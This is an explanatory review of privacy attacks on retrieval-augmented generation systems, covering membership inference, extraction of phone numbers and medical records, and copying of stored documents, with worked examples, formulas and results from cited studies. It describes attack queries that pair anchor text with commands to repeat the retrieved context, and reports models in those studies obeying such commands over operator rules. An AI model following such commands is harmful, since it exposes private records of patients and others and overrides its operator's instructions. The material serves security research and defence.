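# Jailbreaking and data theft from retrieval-augmented generation: from membership inference to the extraction of stored documents

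## How a retrieval system answers, and where it can leak

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers a question by fetching related documents from a store, the retrieval database, and giving them to a large language model together with the question. The model then writes the answer. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to work that Lewis and colleagues published in 2020. A model's training ends at some date and covers specialist subjects thinly, but an operator can add or replace documents in the database without retraining the model. Hospitals, companies and government departments therefore connect commercial models to their own private records, as He, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*.

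The operator of a retrieval system wants users to receive answers, not the documents behind them. But just by typing questions, an attacker may learn that a particular document is in the database, obtain names and phone numbers stored there, or copy much of the database. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) argued in *Unleashing Worms and Extracting Data* that jailbreaking the model (getting it to do what it should refuse) lets an attacker escalate from the first two outcomes to the third. How much the jailbreak itself contributes to that escalation depends on how the system handles a question.

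### One question through a medical chatbot

A clinic might build a chatbot on its patient records. Before anyone asks a question, the clinic's software splits the records into pieces, computes an embedding for each piece and stores the results. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) calls this preparation the offline phase. The system answers questions in what the paper calls the online phase.

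A retrieval system can store documents in small pieces. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* describes a system for two German medical guidelines, on stroke and on narrowed neck arteries, which software had split into 770 pieces of at most 1,024 characters. Other operators store each record whole. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) covers both practices and a third, which turns the text into a graph of linked facts. The choice affects what an attacker can get, because the system fetches whatever unit the operator stored.

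Suppose the clinic has only three documents, each a short, invented patient record, and each embedding has only two numbers. The first number is high for texts about the heart, the second for texts about allergies. In real embeddings, the individual numbers have no such readable meaning, and there are many more of them. *Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot*, on a system for educating orthopaedic patients, reports embeddings of 3,072 numbers.

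A patient now asks whether hay fever tablets can make the heart race. The system embeds the question with the same algorithm that it used for the documents, and gets (0.8, 0.6). It then computes how similar the question's embedding *q* is to each document's embedding *d*. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}=\frac{q_1d_1+q_2d_2}{\sqrt{q_1^2+q_2^2}\;\sqrt{d_1^2+d_2^2}}$$

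The value is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For document A below, the top of the fraction is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. All the embeddings in this example have length 1, so the bottom is 1 and the similarity is 0.96. The last column repeats the calculation for a different question, about an itchy rash, whose embedding is (0, 1).

| Stored document | Embedding | Similarity to the heart question | Similarity to the rash question |
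|---|---|---|---|
| A. Anna Berg, 58, tel. 555-0142. Racing heart since starting hay fever tablets. | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| B. Tom Reyes, 66, tel. 555-0117. High blood pressure, under treatment. | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| C. Mina Sato, 31, tel. 555-0163. Rash after a change of soap. | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The system fetches the *k* documents with the highest similarity. The operator sets *k*, which is called the context size. With *k* = 2, the system fetches documents A and B for the question about the heart. The orthopaedic chatbot fetches up to 5 pieces for each query. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* describes a system for advice after surgery that fetches 20 pieces of up to about 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), so a single question can give the model about 40,000 tokens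 of stored text.

A template then joins everything into one prompt. He and colleagues write this step as

$$p' = p_s \oplus D_k \oplus p$$

where *p* is the user's question, *D<sub>k</sub>* the fetched documents, *p<sub>s</sub>* the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), and ⊕ means joining texts end to end. The model receives this combined text and writes a reply, perhaps that some hay fever tablets can speed up the heart and that a pharmacist can suggest another kind. The reply draws on Anna Berg's record without mentioning Anna Berg.

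### The two conditions of a leak

The patient was supposed to read only that reply, but the model's prompt contained all of documents A and B, including names and phone numbers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes such material in its classification of attacks on AI as private information "not intended for unfiltered access by the user". An ordinary records system would check the user's permissions before handing over a file. The basic pipeline above selects documents by similarity alone, so whether Anna Berg's phone number reaches a stranger depends on what the model writes.

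The operator can tell the model to keep records private, but that instruction is just more text in the same prompt as the records and the user's message. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. He compares a model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges can induce to act on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix this fault in older software. David C considers language models "inherently confusable", so he thinks operators can reduce the risk but not remove it.

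For a stored document to leak, the system must fetch it and the model must reveal it. He and colleagues build both conditions into their definition of an extraction attack. In terms of probability, for a single query:

$$P(\text{leak of } d) = P(d \text{ fetched}) \times P(\text{model reveals } d \mid d \text{ fetched})$$

If either factor is zero, nothing leaks. The question about the heart does not retrieve Mina Sato's record, so even a model that repeats everything in its prompt cannot reveal it. The question does retrieve Anna Berg's record, which only the model's behaviour protects. An attacker who wants Mina Sato's record as well has to ask about something else. The question about a rash retrieves C and A, so the two queries together give the model all three documents. The number of different documents that the model receives during an attack is at most the number of queries times *k*,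 and repeats lower it. Here the limit is four, but the model receives only three because both queries retrieve A.

Attack queries tend to combine anchor text, which decides which documents the system fetches, with a command to repeat them. Qi and colleagues call these parts "information" and "command", and Zhang and colleagues make the same division. Within the command, He and colleagues separate the bare request for a copy from any wording added to get past a refusal. Because an attacker can send the bare request without that wording, researchers can examine what a jailbreak contributes.

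The parts of an attack prompt can interfere with each other. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia et al., 2025) describes retrieval as if it depended only on the anchor text, but a basic system embeds everything the user typed, including the command. He et al. warn that a long jailbreak text may therefore interfere with retrieval. Zhang et al. point out that newer systems add other components. A rewriter rephrases the query before the search, a reranker reorders the search results, and a summariser condenses the documents before the model receives them. Rewriting and reranking affect which documents reach the model. Summarising limits how much of their text the model could repeat, even if it were instructed to do so.

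### Three outcomes, from a yes to a copy

Membership inference means finding out whether a given document is in the database. Arzanipour and colleagues define it as a guessing game. A referee flips a coin to decide whether to pick a document from inside or outside the database. The attacker sends the system a query, receives the answer along with the document, and guesses whether the document came from the database. Blind guessing is right half the time, and the system protects membership if no attacker can do more than negligibly better. Even a single yes or no can do harm. If the database covers patients on a particular treatment, confirming that someone's record is in it reveals that they are receiving that treatment.

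Entity extraction means obtaining particular items from the database, such as names, phone numbers or diagnoses. The attacker need not know the item beforehand but, as Cohen and colleagues note, must know what kind of item to ask for. Document extraction means obtaining as many whole stored documents as possible, and it requires neither a candidate document nor a chosen type of item. It also threatens the operator commercially, because someone with most of a paid chatbot's database could build a rival service from it.

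Researchers differ on how closely an answer must match a stored document to count as a leak. Arzanipour and colleagues count a leak when the answer contains part of the sensitive content word for word. The test used by He and colleagues compares the answer with the whole stored document, and counts the document as extracted if the distance between the two texts stays below a threshold. This allows for changes in capitalization, spacing and spelling, and for slight paraphrase. An answer that gave only Anna Berg's phone number could count as a leak under the first definition but not the second, so success rates from different papers do not always measure the same thing.

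The outcomes have a logical order. An attacker who extracts document A learns Anna Berg's phone number and her complaint, and also learns that the clinic's database contains A. But learning the phone number does not reveal the rest of the record, and confirming that A is in the database adds nothing to the text the attacker already had. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) showed a related order for a model's training data. Anyone able to infer a hidden attribute of a record could use that ability to test whether the record was in the training data, so inferring the attribute is at least as hard as testing membership.

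An attacker who has copied A and B knows that the database holds both, but cannot conclude that C is absent. A membership test can sometimes reveal content, if the attacker can list the possibilities. If the attacker knows all of document A except the last four digits of a phone number, there are 10,000 possible versions, and a good enough test would pick out the right one. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, again for training data, provided the test is accurate enough both at recognising true members and at avoiding false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test would flag about 100 wrong phone numbers along with the right one. If the attacker knows nothing about a record, there is no workable list of candidates to test.

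### Jailbreak and prompt injection

A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types it, and indirect if it arrives in a document or message that the system processes. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model do something it was trained or instructed by its operator to refuse.

*SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a classification of prompt injections, gives stricter definitions. It defines an injection by its method, overriding an instruction that the system trusts, and a jailbreak by its goal, getting past the model's own safety training. The categories overlap, but neither contains the other. A user who makes a translation tool write computer code has injected a prompt without jailbreaking the model. If a model has no system prompt, a user who talks it into producing forbidden content has jailbroken it without overriding any operator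 instruction.

Whether theft from a retrieval database counts as a jailbreak depends on which of these definitions is used. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves "jailbreak" for requests that are off limits in every setting, such as help with a biological weapon. If a request would be acceptable elsewhere but conflicts with the operator's instructions, the paper classes it as direct injection. Reading out a patient's record is routine work for a doctor's assistant, so under this narrow definition the theft is an injection. Under the broader definition, it is a jailbreak if the operator has told the model to keep the records private or if the model's training would lead it to refuse. If neither is true, the model won't refuse a plain request for the documents, and the leak is not a jailbreak under either definition.

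Papers on this subject often use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. Cohen and colleagues write of models "jailbroken through direct or indirect prompt injection", while Zhang and colleagues call that attack and others of the same family simply prompt injection. The software developer Simon Willison complained in a blog post that he kept meeting people who said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking (Willison, 2024), and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) still describes the two as "often conflated". A reader therefore cannot tell from the label alone whether the model would have refused a plain request, which depends on what the command asked for and what the operator had told the model.

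### What a black-box attacker can see and do

A black-box attacker can use a system but cannot inspect its internals. For the clinic's chatbot, this could be any member of the public with access to the chat window. He and colleagues describe an attacker who can submit any text and read the final reply, but who does not know which model the clinic uses, what the system prompt contains, how the search works or what is in the database, and cannot add documents or change any component. Zhang and colleagues allow a limited number of queries and assume that the attacker can usually guess the general subject of the database, which is easy for a medical chatbot. Cohen and colleagues add that the target must accept users' text, reply automatically and permit repeated use, as many question-and-answer chatbots do.

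The attacker also cannot see which documents the system fetched. If a reply contains what looks like a patient's record, the language model may have invented it, and the attacker has no copy of the database to check it against. Researchers who attack their own database can check, and count only true copies.

How much a "black-box" attacker knows varies from paper to paper. Arzanipour and colleagues treat access to the system and knowledge of its data separately, since an outsider may already hold some of the documents, for instance from an earlier leak. NIST uses "gray-box" for attackers whose knowledge lies between none and full. Cohen and colleagues call their setting black-box, but their attacker knows which embedding algorithm the target uses and can run it on any text. This attacker can calculate a query's embedding before sending it and adjust the anchor text until the embedding lands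 in the desired place. The attacker in He and colleagues' work lacks this knowledge of the target's search and has to rely on the system's replies for guidance.

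## Asking whether a document is in the database

An attacker who already has a copy of a record can paste it into the chat and ask whether the clinic holds it. Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen (2024), in *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?*, measured how often a retrieval system answers that question correctly. They note that a company could also use this test legitimately, to show in a legal case that someone had taken its documents without permission.

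### The direct question

The pasted candidate serves as the anchor text, because a query that consists mostly of a stored text has almost the same embedding as that text. Instead of telling the model to repeat documents, Anderson and colleagues wrapped the candidate in a short question about whether it appeared in the context and requested a one-word answer. They tried five wordings, none of which contained a jailbreak. One also told the model to answer no if it was unsure.

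The researchers took 10,000 texts from HealthCareMagic, a collection of patients' questions and doctors' replies, and 10,000 emails from the Enron corporation. They put 8,000 texts from each collection in the retrieval database and left out the other 2,000. They then asked the system about 2,000 stored texts and 2,000 left-out texts. For each query, the system fetched four documents (*k* = 4) and passed them to one of three models: Google's Flan-UL2, Meta's Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B. About 6% of the replies contained neither a yes nor a no, and the researchers counted these as a no.

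The table gives the share of stored texts for which the system answered yes (true positives) and the share of unstored texts for which it did (false positives). The last two columns give the results of the same attack against a system whose template forbids such questions.

| Texts | Model | True positives | False positives | True positives, question forbidden | False positives, question forbidden |
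|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Flan | 100% | 61% | 67% | 2% |
| Medical | Llama | 95% | 20% | 9% | 0% |
| Medical | Mistral | 42% | 10% | 11% | 1% |
| Enron | Flan | 100% | 56% | 77% | 4% |
| Enron | Llama | 78% | 30% | 42% | 4% |
| Enron | Mistral | 61% | 17% | 52% | 6% |

Each row's undefended figures use the prompt wording that gave the fewest false positives, so the models differ partly because their prompts did. Mistral appears to give few false positives on the medical texts because its row uses the wording that told the model to answer no when in doubt. With the wording that worked best on average, Mistral answered yes for 97% of the stored medical texts and 69% of the unstored ones.

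Retrieval caused few of the errors. The system fetched over 95% of the stored candidates, whichever wording the attacker used. For unstored candidates, it found an exact match at most once in 2,000 attempts. It still fetched the four nearest documents each time, such as messages from other patients with similar complaints. A false positive therefore means that the model mistook a similar text for the candidate. Flan also answered yes to the few stored candidates that the system had failed to fetch, so some of its correct answers were luck.

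Flan answered yes too often, but it gave "yes" a higher probability when the text was in the database. Some interfaces show users the probability a language model assigns to each token it writes. Anderson and colleagues tested an attacker who could see these probabilities and who trained 40 small classifiers on example texts already known to be in or out of the database. Even with a cut-off so strict that no unstored text passed, this attacker identified 85% of the stored medical texts when the system used Flan, 73% with Llama and 36% with Mistral.

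### How much a yes is worth

In the experiment, half of the candidates were in the database. An attacker working through a long list of people would usually face much worse odds. Suppose someone has 10,000 patient messages and the clinic's database holds 100 of them. At Llama's rates on medical data, 95 of the 100 stored messages draw a yes, but so do 1,980 of the 9,900 others. Of the 2,075 yeses, fewer than 5% are right:

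$$P(\text{stored}\mid\text{yes})=\frac{0.95\times0.01}{0.95\times0.01+0.20\times0.99}\approx 0.046$$

If half of the candidates are stored, the same rates make a yes correct 83% of the time. An attacker with good reason to suspect that one particular record is in the database is closer to that case. The attacker with the long list can still use the answers to cut 10,000 names to about 2,000, losing five of the hundred patients, but the answers don't prove that any one person is a patient. Repeating the question would add little, because the system would again retrieve the similar records that misled the model.

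The false-positive rate matters most here. If it fell from 20% to 1% and the true-positive rate stayed the same, a positive result would be correct about half the time. Researchers therefore often report the share of stored texts that an attack identifies while wrongly flagging at most 1% of texts that aren't stored.

Papers on these attacks also report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen stored text a higher score than a randomly chosen unstored one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. The AUC doesn't depend on what share of the candidates are stored, so when a long list contains few stored texts, an attack with a high AUC can still be wrong about most of the texts it labels as stored.

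### Forbidding the question

Anderson and colleagues then added two rules to the prompt template, declaring it illegal to repeat the context or to ask whether a particular text appeared in it. They told the model to reply "unanswerable" in either case. For Llama, they put the rules in its separate section for the operator's instructions.

Llama's true positives fell from 95% to 9% on the medical texts and from 78% to 42% on Enron. The 42% figure is hard to reconcile with another count in the same paper. With one of the wordings, 95% of the defended Llama's replies about Enron emails contained neither a yes nor a no, which would leave at most about 10% true positives. The rules may have worked much better against some wordings than others.

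Flan never replied "unanswerable", but the rules changed its answers all the same. Its true positives fell by a third on the medical texts, while its false positives dropped from 61% to 2%. The attack's AUC rose as a result, from 0.81 to 0.85 on the medical texts and from 0.82 to 0.88 on Enron. (For a plain yes or no, the AUC works out as half of 1 plus the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. On the medical texts that gives 0.70 before and 0.83 after, a steeper rise than the paper reports.)

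The difference is large for the attacker with the long list. If 1 candidate in 100 is stored, a yes from the undefended Flan is right less than 2% of the time, and a yes from the defended one about 25% of the time. Even for Llama on Enron, where the rules roughly halved the number of stored texts found, they raised the share of yes answers that were right from 3% to about 10%. In every row of the table, the rules made yes answers less frequent and more likely to be right.

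A stricter version for Llama moved the fetched documents into the operator's section as well. This cut the true positive rate to 0% on the medical texts and 1% on Enron. It was less effective against the attacker who could see probabilities. On Enron, that attacker's AUC rose from 0.83 with no defence to 0.92 with the stricter one.

Instructions of this kind also had mixed results in a related setting. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) tested whether an attacker could identify the worked examples that an operator had put in a model's prompt. Instructing the model not to reveal anything about the prompt made asking it directly less effective on one dataset, but not on the others. The instruction did not weaken another attack, called Repeat, which in some cases worked better with the instruction in place.

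### Membership from ordinary answers

Asking directly whether a document is in the database is easy to forbid because it is an unusual question for a user to ask. But answers to ordinary questions also leak information about what the database holds. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, explains that answers tend to be more accurate and more consistent when the database holds the document in question. An attacker who has the document can check the answers against it.

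Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built their Interrogation Attack on this difference. The attacker gives the candidate document to a language model of their own, which writes a one-line summary and 30 yes-or-no questions about the details. A second model, also with the document in front of it, supplies the correct answers. The attacker then puts the questions to the target system, each with the summary in front so that the system fetches the right document, and computes a score:

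$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{1}[r_i=g_i]-\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[r_i=\text{don't know}]\Big)$$

Here *n* is the number of questions, *r<sub>i</sub>* is the system's answer to question *i*, and *g<sub>i</sub>* is the correct answer. Each bracketed term is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and *λ* sets the penalty for "don't know". If *λ* is 1, a system that gives 27 right answers, 2 wrong answers and 1 "don't know" scores 26/30, or 0.87. One that gives 12 right answers, 4 wrong answers and 14 "don't know" responses scores −2/30, or −0.07. The penalty helps because a system that lacks the document often responds "don't know", which is stronger evidence that the document is absent than a wrong guess.

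Naseh and colleagues tested the attack on three collections of scientific and medical documents with four models, on systems that rephrased each query before searching. The AUC ranged from 0.93 to 0.995. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack found between 26% and 91% of the stored documents, depending on the model and the collection. If 1 candidate in 100 were stored, about 20% to 50% of positive results would be correct, compared with 5% for Llama in the direct test. The direct question did badly on these systems, with an accuracy of 52% to 81% on balanced sets, where guessing gives 50%.

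The questions also look fairly ordinary. Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4o classify queries as natural or as attempts to probe the system's documents. It flagged all of the direct questions and 1.2% of their own. The attack did worse in a later test by another group, which used a smaller model as the detector. On one collection, that model flagged 44% of the Interrogation Attack's questions and 15% of ordinary users' questions.

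The attack assumes that the document is long and specific enough to support 30 separate questions, which a three-line patient record would not be. The attacker also needs similar documents known to be outside the database to decide what score counts as high. Errors arise when the model can answer the questions without the document, either unaided or by using similar documents in the database. For a paper on sensors for ball-shaped robots, one question was whether such robots have a sealed outer shell, which a model might well answer correctly without the paper. Naseh and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the unstored documents before testing, so a database full of near-identical forms or contracts would probably produce more false positives than they found. *E-MIA* (2026) describes a related attack that uses exam-style questions.

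*Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of questions by asking broader ones. An explanation of a sentence or two may contain several details from the document, so it can give the attacker more information than a yes or no. The attack splits each reply into sentences, and a small language model judges whether the candidate document entails any of them, meaning that the sentence must be true if the document is. A question scores 1 if the document entails at least one sentence and loses 1 if the reply amounts to "I don't know". The attacker averages the scores over five questions.

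Measuring entailment avoids a weakness of simpler comparisons, which can rate a vague reply on the right subject as similar to a document even when the reply contains nothing from it. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence about the excerpts' lack of detail had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to the document but an entailment probability of only 0.24.

The AUC ranged from 0.76, with Gemma2-2B, the smallest of the four models tested, to 0.991. When the researchers asked the same questions with retrieval switched off, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.52, so the signal came from the fetched documents rather than from hints in the questions. On the same systems, the Interrogation Attack, which was designed for 30 questions, scored between 0.63 and 0.93 with only five.

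Like the Interrogation Attack, this one needs long and distinctive documents, and similar documents in the database can mislead it. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attacker who has the candidate document but no others from the database. However, they choose the cut-off score using documents already known to be in or out of the database, and a real outsider would have to obtain such a set. The test systems also had strict instructions to reply "I don't know" when the fetched documents did not contain the answer. Operators give that instruction to stop models from inventing things, but it may have helped the attack by making a document's absence easier to detect.

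An instruction against copying made almost no difference to the attack. When Nguyen and colleagues told the model to summarise the documents and never repeat them directly, the AUC stayed within 0.02 of its earlier value on all three collections. Anderson and colleagues tested a different rule, which forbade membership questions. It isn't clear how an operator would word a rule against the questions used in this attack without also refusing ordinary users.

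### Changing the text or the length limit

Two other attacks send nearly the same query more than once and look at what changes. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2025) present the first in *DCMI*. They argue that the other documents retrieved with the candidate obscure its effect on the answer. If an attacker asks directly about the candidate, for example, similar records can push the model towards a yes whether or not the candidate is there.

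Their attacker therefore asks twice whether a text is correct, once with the original and once with a version in which a language model has replaced about 6% of the words, typically adjectives and adverbs, with their opposites. In the clinic's case, the altered version of Anna Berg's record might describe a slow heart instead of a racing one. If the database holds the record, the altered version contradicts it and the model's yes should turn into a no. If the database holds only similar records, both versions should get the same answer. With a yes counted as 1 and a no as 0, the test is a subtraction:

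$$f(q)-f(q')=\begin{cases}1 & \text{stored}\\ 0\text{ or }-1 & \text{not stored}\end{cases}$$

where *q* contains the original text and *q′* the altered one. Whatever the other documents contribute to both answers cancels out.

The attack's best result, an AUC of 0.974, required the attacker to see the model's probabilities and already have a sample of the database for tuning. The attack did less well when the attacker had only the text of the replies. On a standard system running Llama-2-7B, with half of the candidate documents stored, it was then right about 75% of the time for medical texts and 66% for papers on COVID-19. Asking the model directly gave the right answer 54% of the time on both, so the strong result that Anderson and colleagues had with Llama-3-8B does not hold for every model.

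Gao and colleagues also attacked their own installations of Dify and MaxKB, two products that companies use to build retrieval systems. Their attack reached 62% accuracy on Dify and 74% on MaxKB, compared with 52% and 54% for the direct question. An instruction to ignore requests about the database lowered the attack's AUC only from 0.75 to 0.71. One likely reason is that the attacker asks whether a statement is right and doesn't mention the database.

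In the second attack, the attacker varies the maximum length of the reply. In *BudgetLeak*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) take the question half of a record, such as a patient's message, and send it to the system 14 times with limits from 10 to 270 tokens. They compare each reply with the answer half, which the attacker already has. Replies always improve as the limit rises, but they improve faster if the database holds the record, because the model then receives the real answer and only the length limit prevents it from giving that answer.

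On HealthCareMagic with Llama-3-8B, the attack was right 98% of the time if the attacker could build a copy of the target system, with the same components and similar data, and train a classifier on it. An attacker without that knowledge can sort a batch of candidates into two groups by how their replies develop, and assume the group with the better replies is the stored one. This method was right 86% of the time with Llama but only 67% with Mistral. Half the candidates in the batches were stored, and the paper does not show how well the sorting would work if only 1 in 100 were.

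The main assumption is that the attacker can set the length limit. Li and colleagues call their attack black-box, while Nguyen and colleagues class it as gray-box because the attacker needs this control. A patient typing into the clinic's chat window could not normally set the limit, though a developer with programming access to the same system might be able to. In one test, two or three queries gave nearly the same accuracy as fourteen, but the share of stored texts found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% dropped from 11.5% to about 1%.

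### What a jailbreak could add

Anderson and colleagues expected attackers to respond to the template rules by adding prompt-injection techniques to the question, but they did not test this. Results from similar defences suggest that it could work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences that mark or repeat the trusted part of a prompt to keep the model on its task. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. However, those attacks tried to take over an AI agent's task, and none asked a membership question.

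If a jailbreak did overcome the rules, the model would give the answers it had been withholding. For Llama on medical texts, that might raise true positives from 9% back to 95%, and false positives back to 20%. A jailbreak would have made little difference on the undefended systems, because about 94% of their replies already contained a yes or a no. Their errors were wrong answers, not refusals, and making a model more compliant doesn't make it better at telling two similar records apart. Attacks based on ordinary questions don't need a jailbreak either, because the operator wouldn't want the model to refuse those questions.

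A jailbreak could instead make the model print the fetched documents rather than answer yes or no. The attacker could then compare them with the candidate directly, which would remove most of the false positives. With *k* = 4, the attacker would also get at least three records they did not already have.

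## Pulling out phone numbers and medical records

A membership test requires a copy of the document, which most attackers don't have. They can still ask for a type of information, such as phone numbers or diagnoses. In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how many such items a retrieval system reveals in response to a plain request. They obtained hundreds of items, and some replies also contained whole emails and patients' messages.

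### Why the query has two parts

This paper introduced the division of an attack query into anchor text and a command. Earlier attacks on language models needed only one of the two. Extracting memorised training data involves no search to steer, and a chatbot's system prompt stays the same from one query to the next. In a retrieval system, the documents in the prompt change with every query, so the attacker has to steer the search and get the model to copy the results.

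If someone sent the clinic's chatbot only the command 250 times, every query would have the same embedding and the system would fetch the same documents each time. With *k* = 2, the attacker would get at most two records. With 250 different anchor texts and no command, the system would fetch hundreds of records, but the model would mostly use them to write ordinary answers. Zeng and colleagues tried this on a medical database with Llama-2-7B. The system fetched 442 different records, and the model closely copied 12. When they added a short request to repeat all the context, the system fetched fewer records, 332, but the model closely copied 108.

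In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses anchor text to retrieve documents that contain a particular kind of item. To find phone numbers and email addresses, Zeng and colleagues used phrases that people typically write just before giving their contact details. The embedding of such a phrase tends to be close to the embeddings of emails that contain similar phrases. To find medical records, they asked for advice about a named disease. An attacker can take disease names from the World Health Organization's classification of diseases or have a chatbot list them. A chatbot can also produce a hundred variations on a phrase.

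In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to extract as much of the database as possible, whatever it contains. Zeng and colleagues used random snippets from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, as anchor texts. The system fetches the *k* nearest documents even if a snippet is about gardening and unrelated to the clinic, so different snippets tend to fetch different records. They limited the snippets to 15 tokens because a longer random text might interfere with the command.

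### How they counted a leak

One database held about 500,000 Enron emails and the other about 200,000 HealthCareMagic dialogues, with each email or dialogue stored as one document. The emails come from the accounts of 150 people and became public after the investigation into the company, according to *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026). The researchers sent 250 prompts per attack to systems running Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-2-13B-Chat or GPT-3.5. The systems retrieved two documents per prompt (*k* = 2), so each attack retrieved 500 documents, counting repeats.

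They counted two kinds of copying. An exact excerpt is a passage of at least 20 tokens, or roughly 15 words, that the model repeated word for word. A near-copy is a reply with a score above 0.5 on ROUGE-L, a measure of how much two texts overlap. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has *L* words, the document has *m* and the reply has *n*, the score in its usual form is

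$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

This measure tolerates corrected spelling and small changes of wording. It can also accept an incomplete copy: a reply containing only the first 40 words of a 100-word email would score 80/140, or 0.57.

For the targeted attack on the Enron emails, the researchers counted each personal item in the replies, so an email signature with three phone numbers could count three times. For the medical database, they counted a record if it named the disease in question and the model repeated a passage from it. A "targeted medical record" may therefore have leaked only in part.

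### What came out

| Database | Model | Untargeted: exact excerpts | Untargeted: near-copies | Targeted: exact excerpts | Targeted: personal items or medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Llama-2-7B | 117 | 113 | 135 | 89 |
| Medical | Llama-2-13B | 86 | 89 | 58 | 41 |
| Medical | GPT-3.5 | 106 | 112 | 195 | 148 |
| Enron | Llama-2-7B | 55 | 112 | 41 | 107 |
| Enron | Llama-2-13B | 96 | 179 | 100 | 256 |
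| Enron | GPT-3.5 | 122 | 208 | 106 | 205 |

The targeted attack extracted between 107 and 256 personal items from the Enron emails and between 41 and 148 medical records, depending on the model. Llama-2-13B leaked the fewest medical records but the most personal items, so no model was the safest on both.

The more effective anchor text differed between the two databases. In the medical database, disease names retrieved 445 different dialogues, compared with 331 for random web text, probably because they led the search to different parts of the collection. On Enron, random text retrieved 452 different emails, compared with 322 for phrases that introduce a phone number. Those phrases resemble one another, so they often retrieve the same emails.

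The highest count of near-copies, 208 from Enron with GPT-3.5, can be broken down into the two conditions of a leak. The system fetched 452 different emails for 500 slots, and the model closely copied 46% of them:

$$500\times\frac{452}{500}\times\frac{208}{452}=208$$

That is about 42% of the retrieval slots but only 0.04% of the database. At the same rate, copying all 500,000 emails would take about 600,000 prompts, and in practice more, because new queries would increasingly fetch emails the attacker already had. Even if the model copied every retrieved email perfectly, the attacker would need at least 250,000 prompts with *k* = 2. An attack of this size is still a serious breach for the people whose messages leak.

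### Where the numbers disagree

The paper's text does not always match its tables. The text gives 112 exact excerpts for GPT-3.5 on Enron, but the results table gives 122. Another table, apparently for the same set-up, gives 123, so 112 is probably a mistake. The introduction reports that the models output exact or very similar records at rates "near 50%". That is the share of prompts that produced a leak, and it fits the GPT-3.5 results, which range from 46% to 50%. With Llama-2-7B on Enron, 22% of prompts produced an exact excerpt and 29% a near-copy. As a share of the retrieval slots, near-copies ranged from 18% to 42%.

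Some repeated measurements also differ. In the main results, the targeted attack on Llama-2-7B obtained 107 personal items and 112 near-copies from Enron. In a comparison of embedding models, the figures are 80 and 131 for what looks like the same configuration. Randomness in the model's writing may explain part of the difference, but the queries or the database must also have changed between runs, because the number of emails fetched differs too, and the system fetches them before the model writes anything. A gap of 20 or 30 items between two rows is therefore weak evidence that one model leaks more than another.

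The embedding model had a larger effect in some cases. In the untargeted attack on the medical database, replacing the standard model with e5-base-v2 raised the number of different dialogues retrieved from 331 to 478 and the number of exact excerpts from 118 to 188. On Enron, the same change reduced the number of near-copies from 131 to 69.

In *ALDEN*, Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) reran the targeted attack with 250 queries and *k* = 3. With Llama-2-7B, they extracted 88 targeted items from the medical database, almost the same as the original 89, and 150 from Enron. With GPT-4, they extracted 101 and 251, so the stronger model did not reduce the leakage.

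In the rerun on the medical database, GPT-4 leaked a document for each of the 750 retrieval slots, but only 153 of them were different. The original disease queries had fetched 445 different dialogues with only 500 slots, so the rerun probably used a less varied set of anchor texts. Lyu and colleagues then used an attack that picks each new topic to be unlike earlier ones, and obtained 636 different documents from the same system. The original attack still works on some current models. Zhang and colleagues ran it on Enron with 200 queries and recovered 69.5% of the maximum possible number of documents from GPT-5.1, but 20.7% from o4-mini.

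### From the database or from memory

A model can also produce a real phone number it memorised in training. This matters for the Enron emails because, as *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) notes, they are part of The Pile, a public collection of training text. In the tests above, Zeng and colleagues compared each reply with the documents the system had just fetched, so an email recalled from training would count only if the system had also fetched it.

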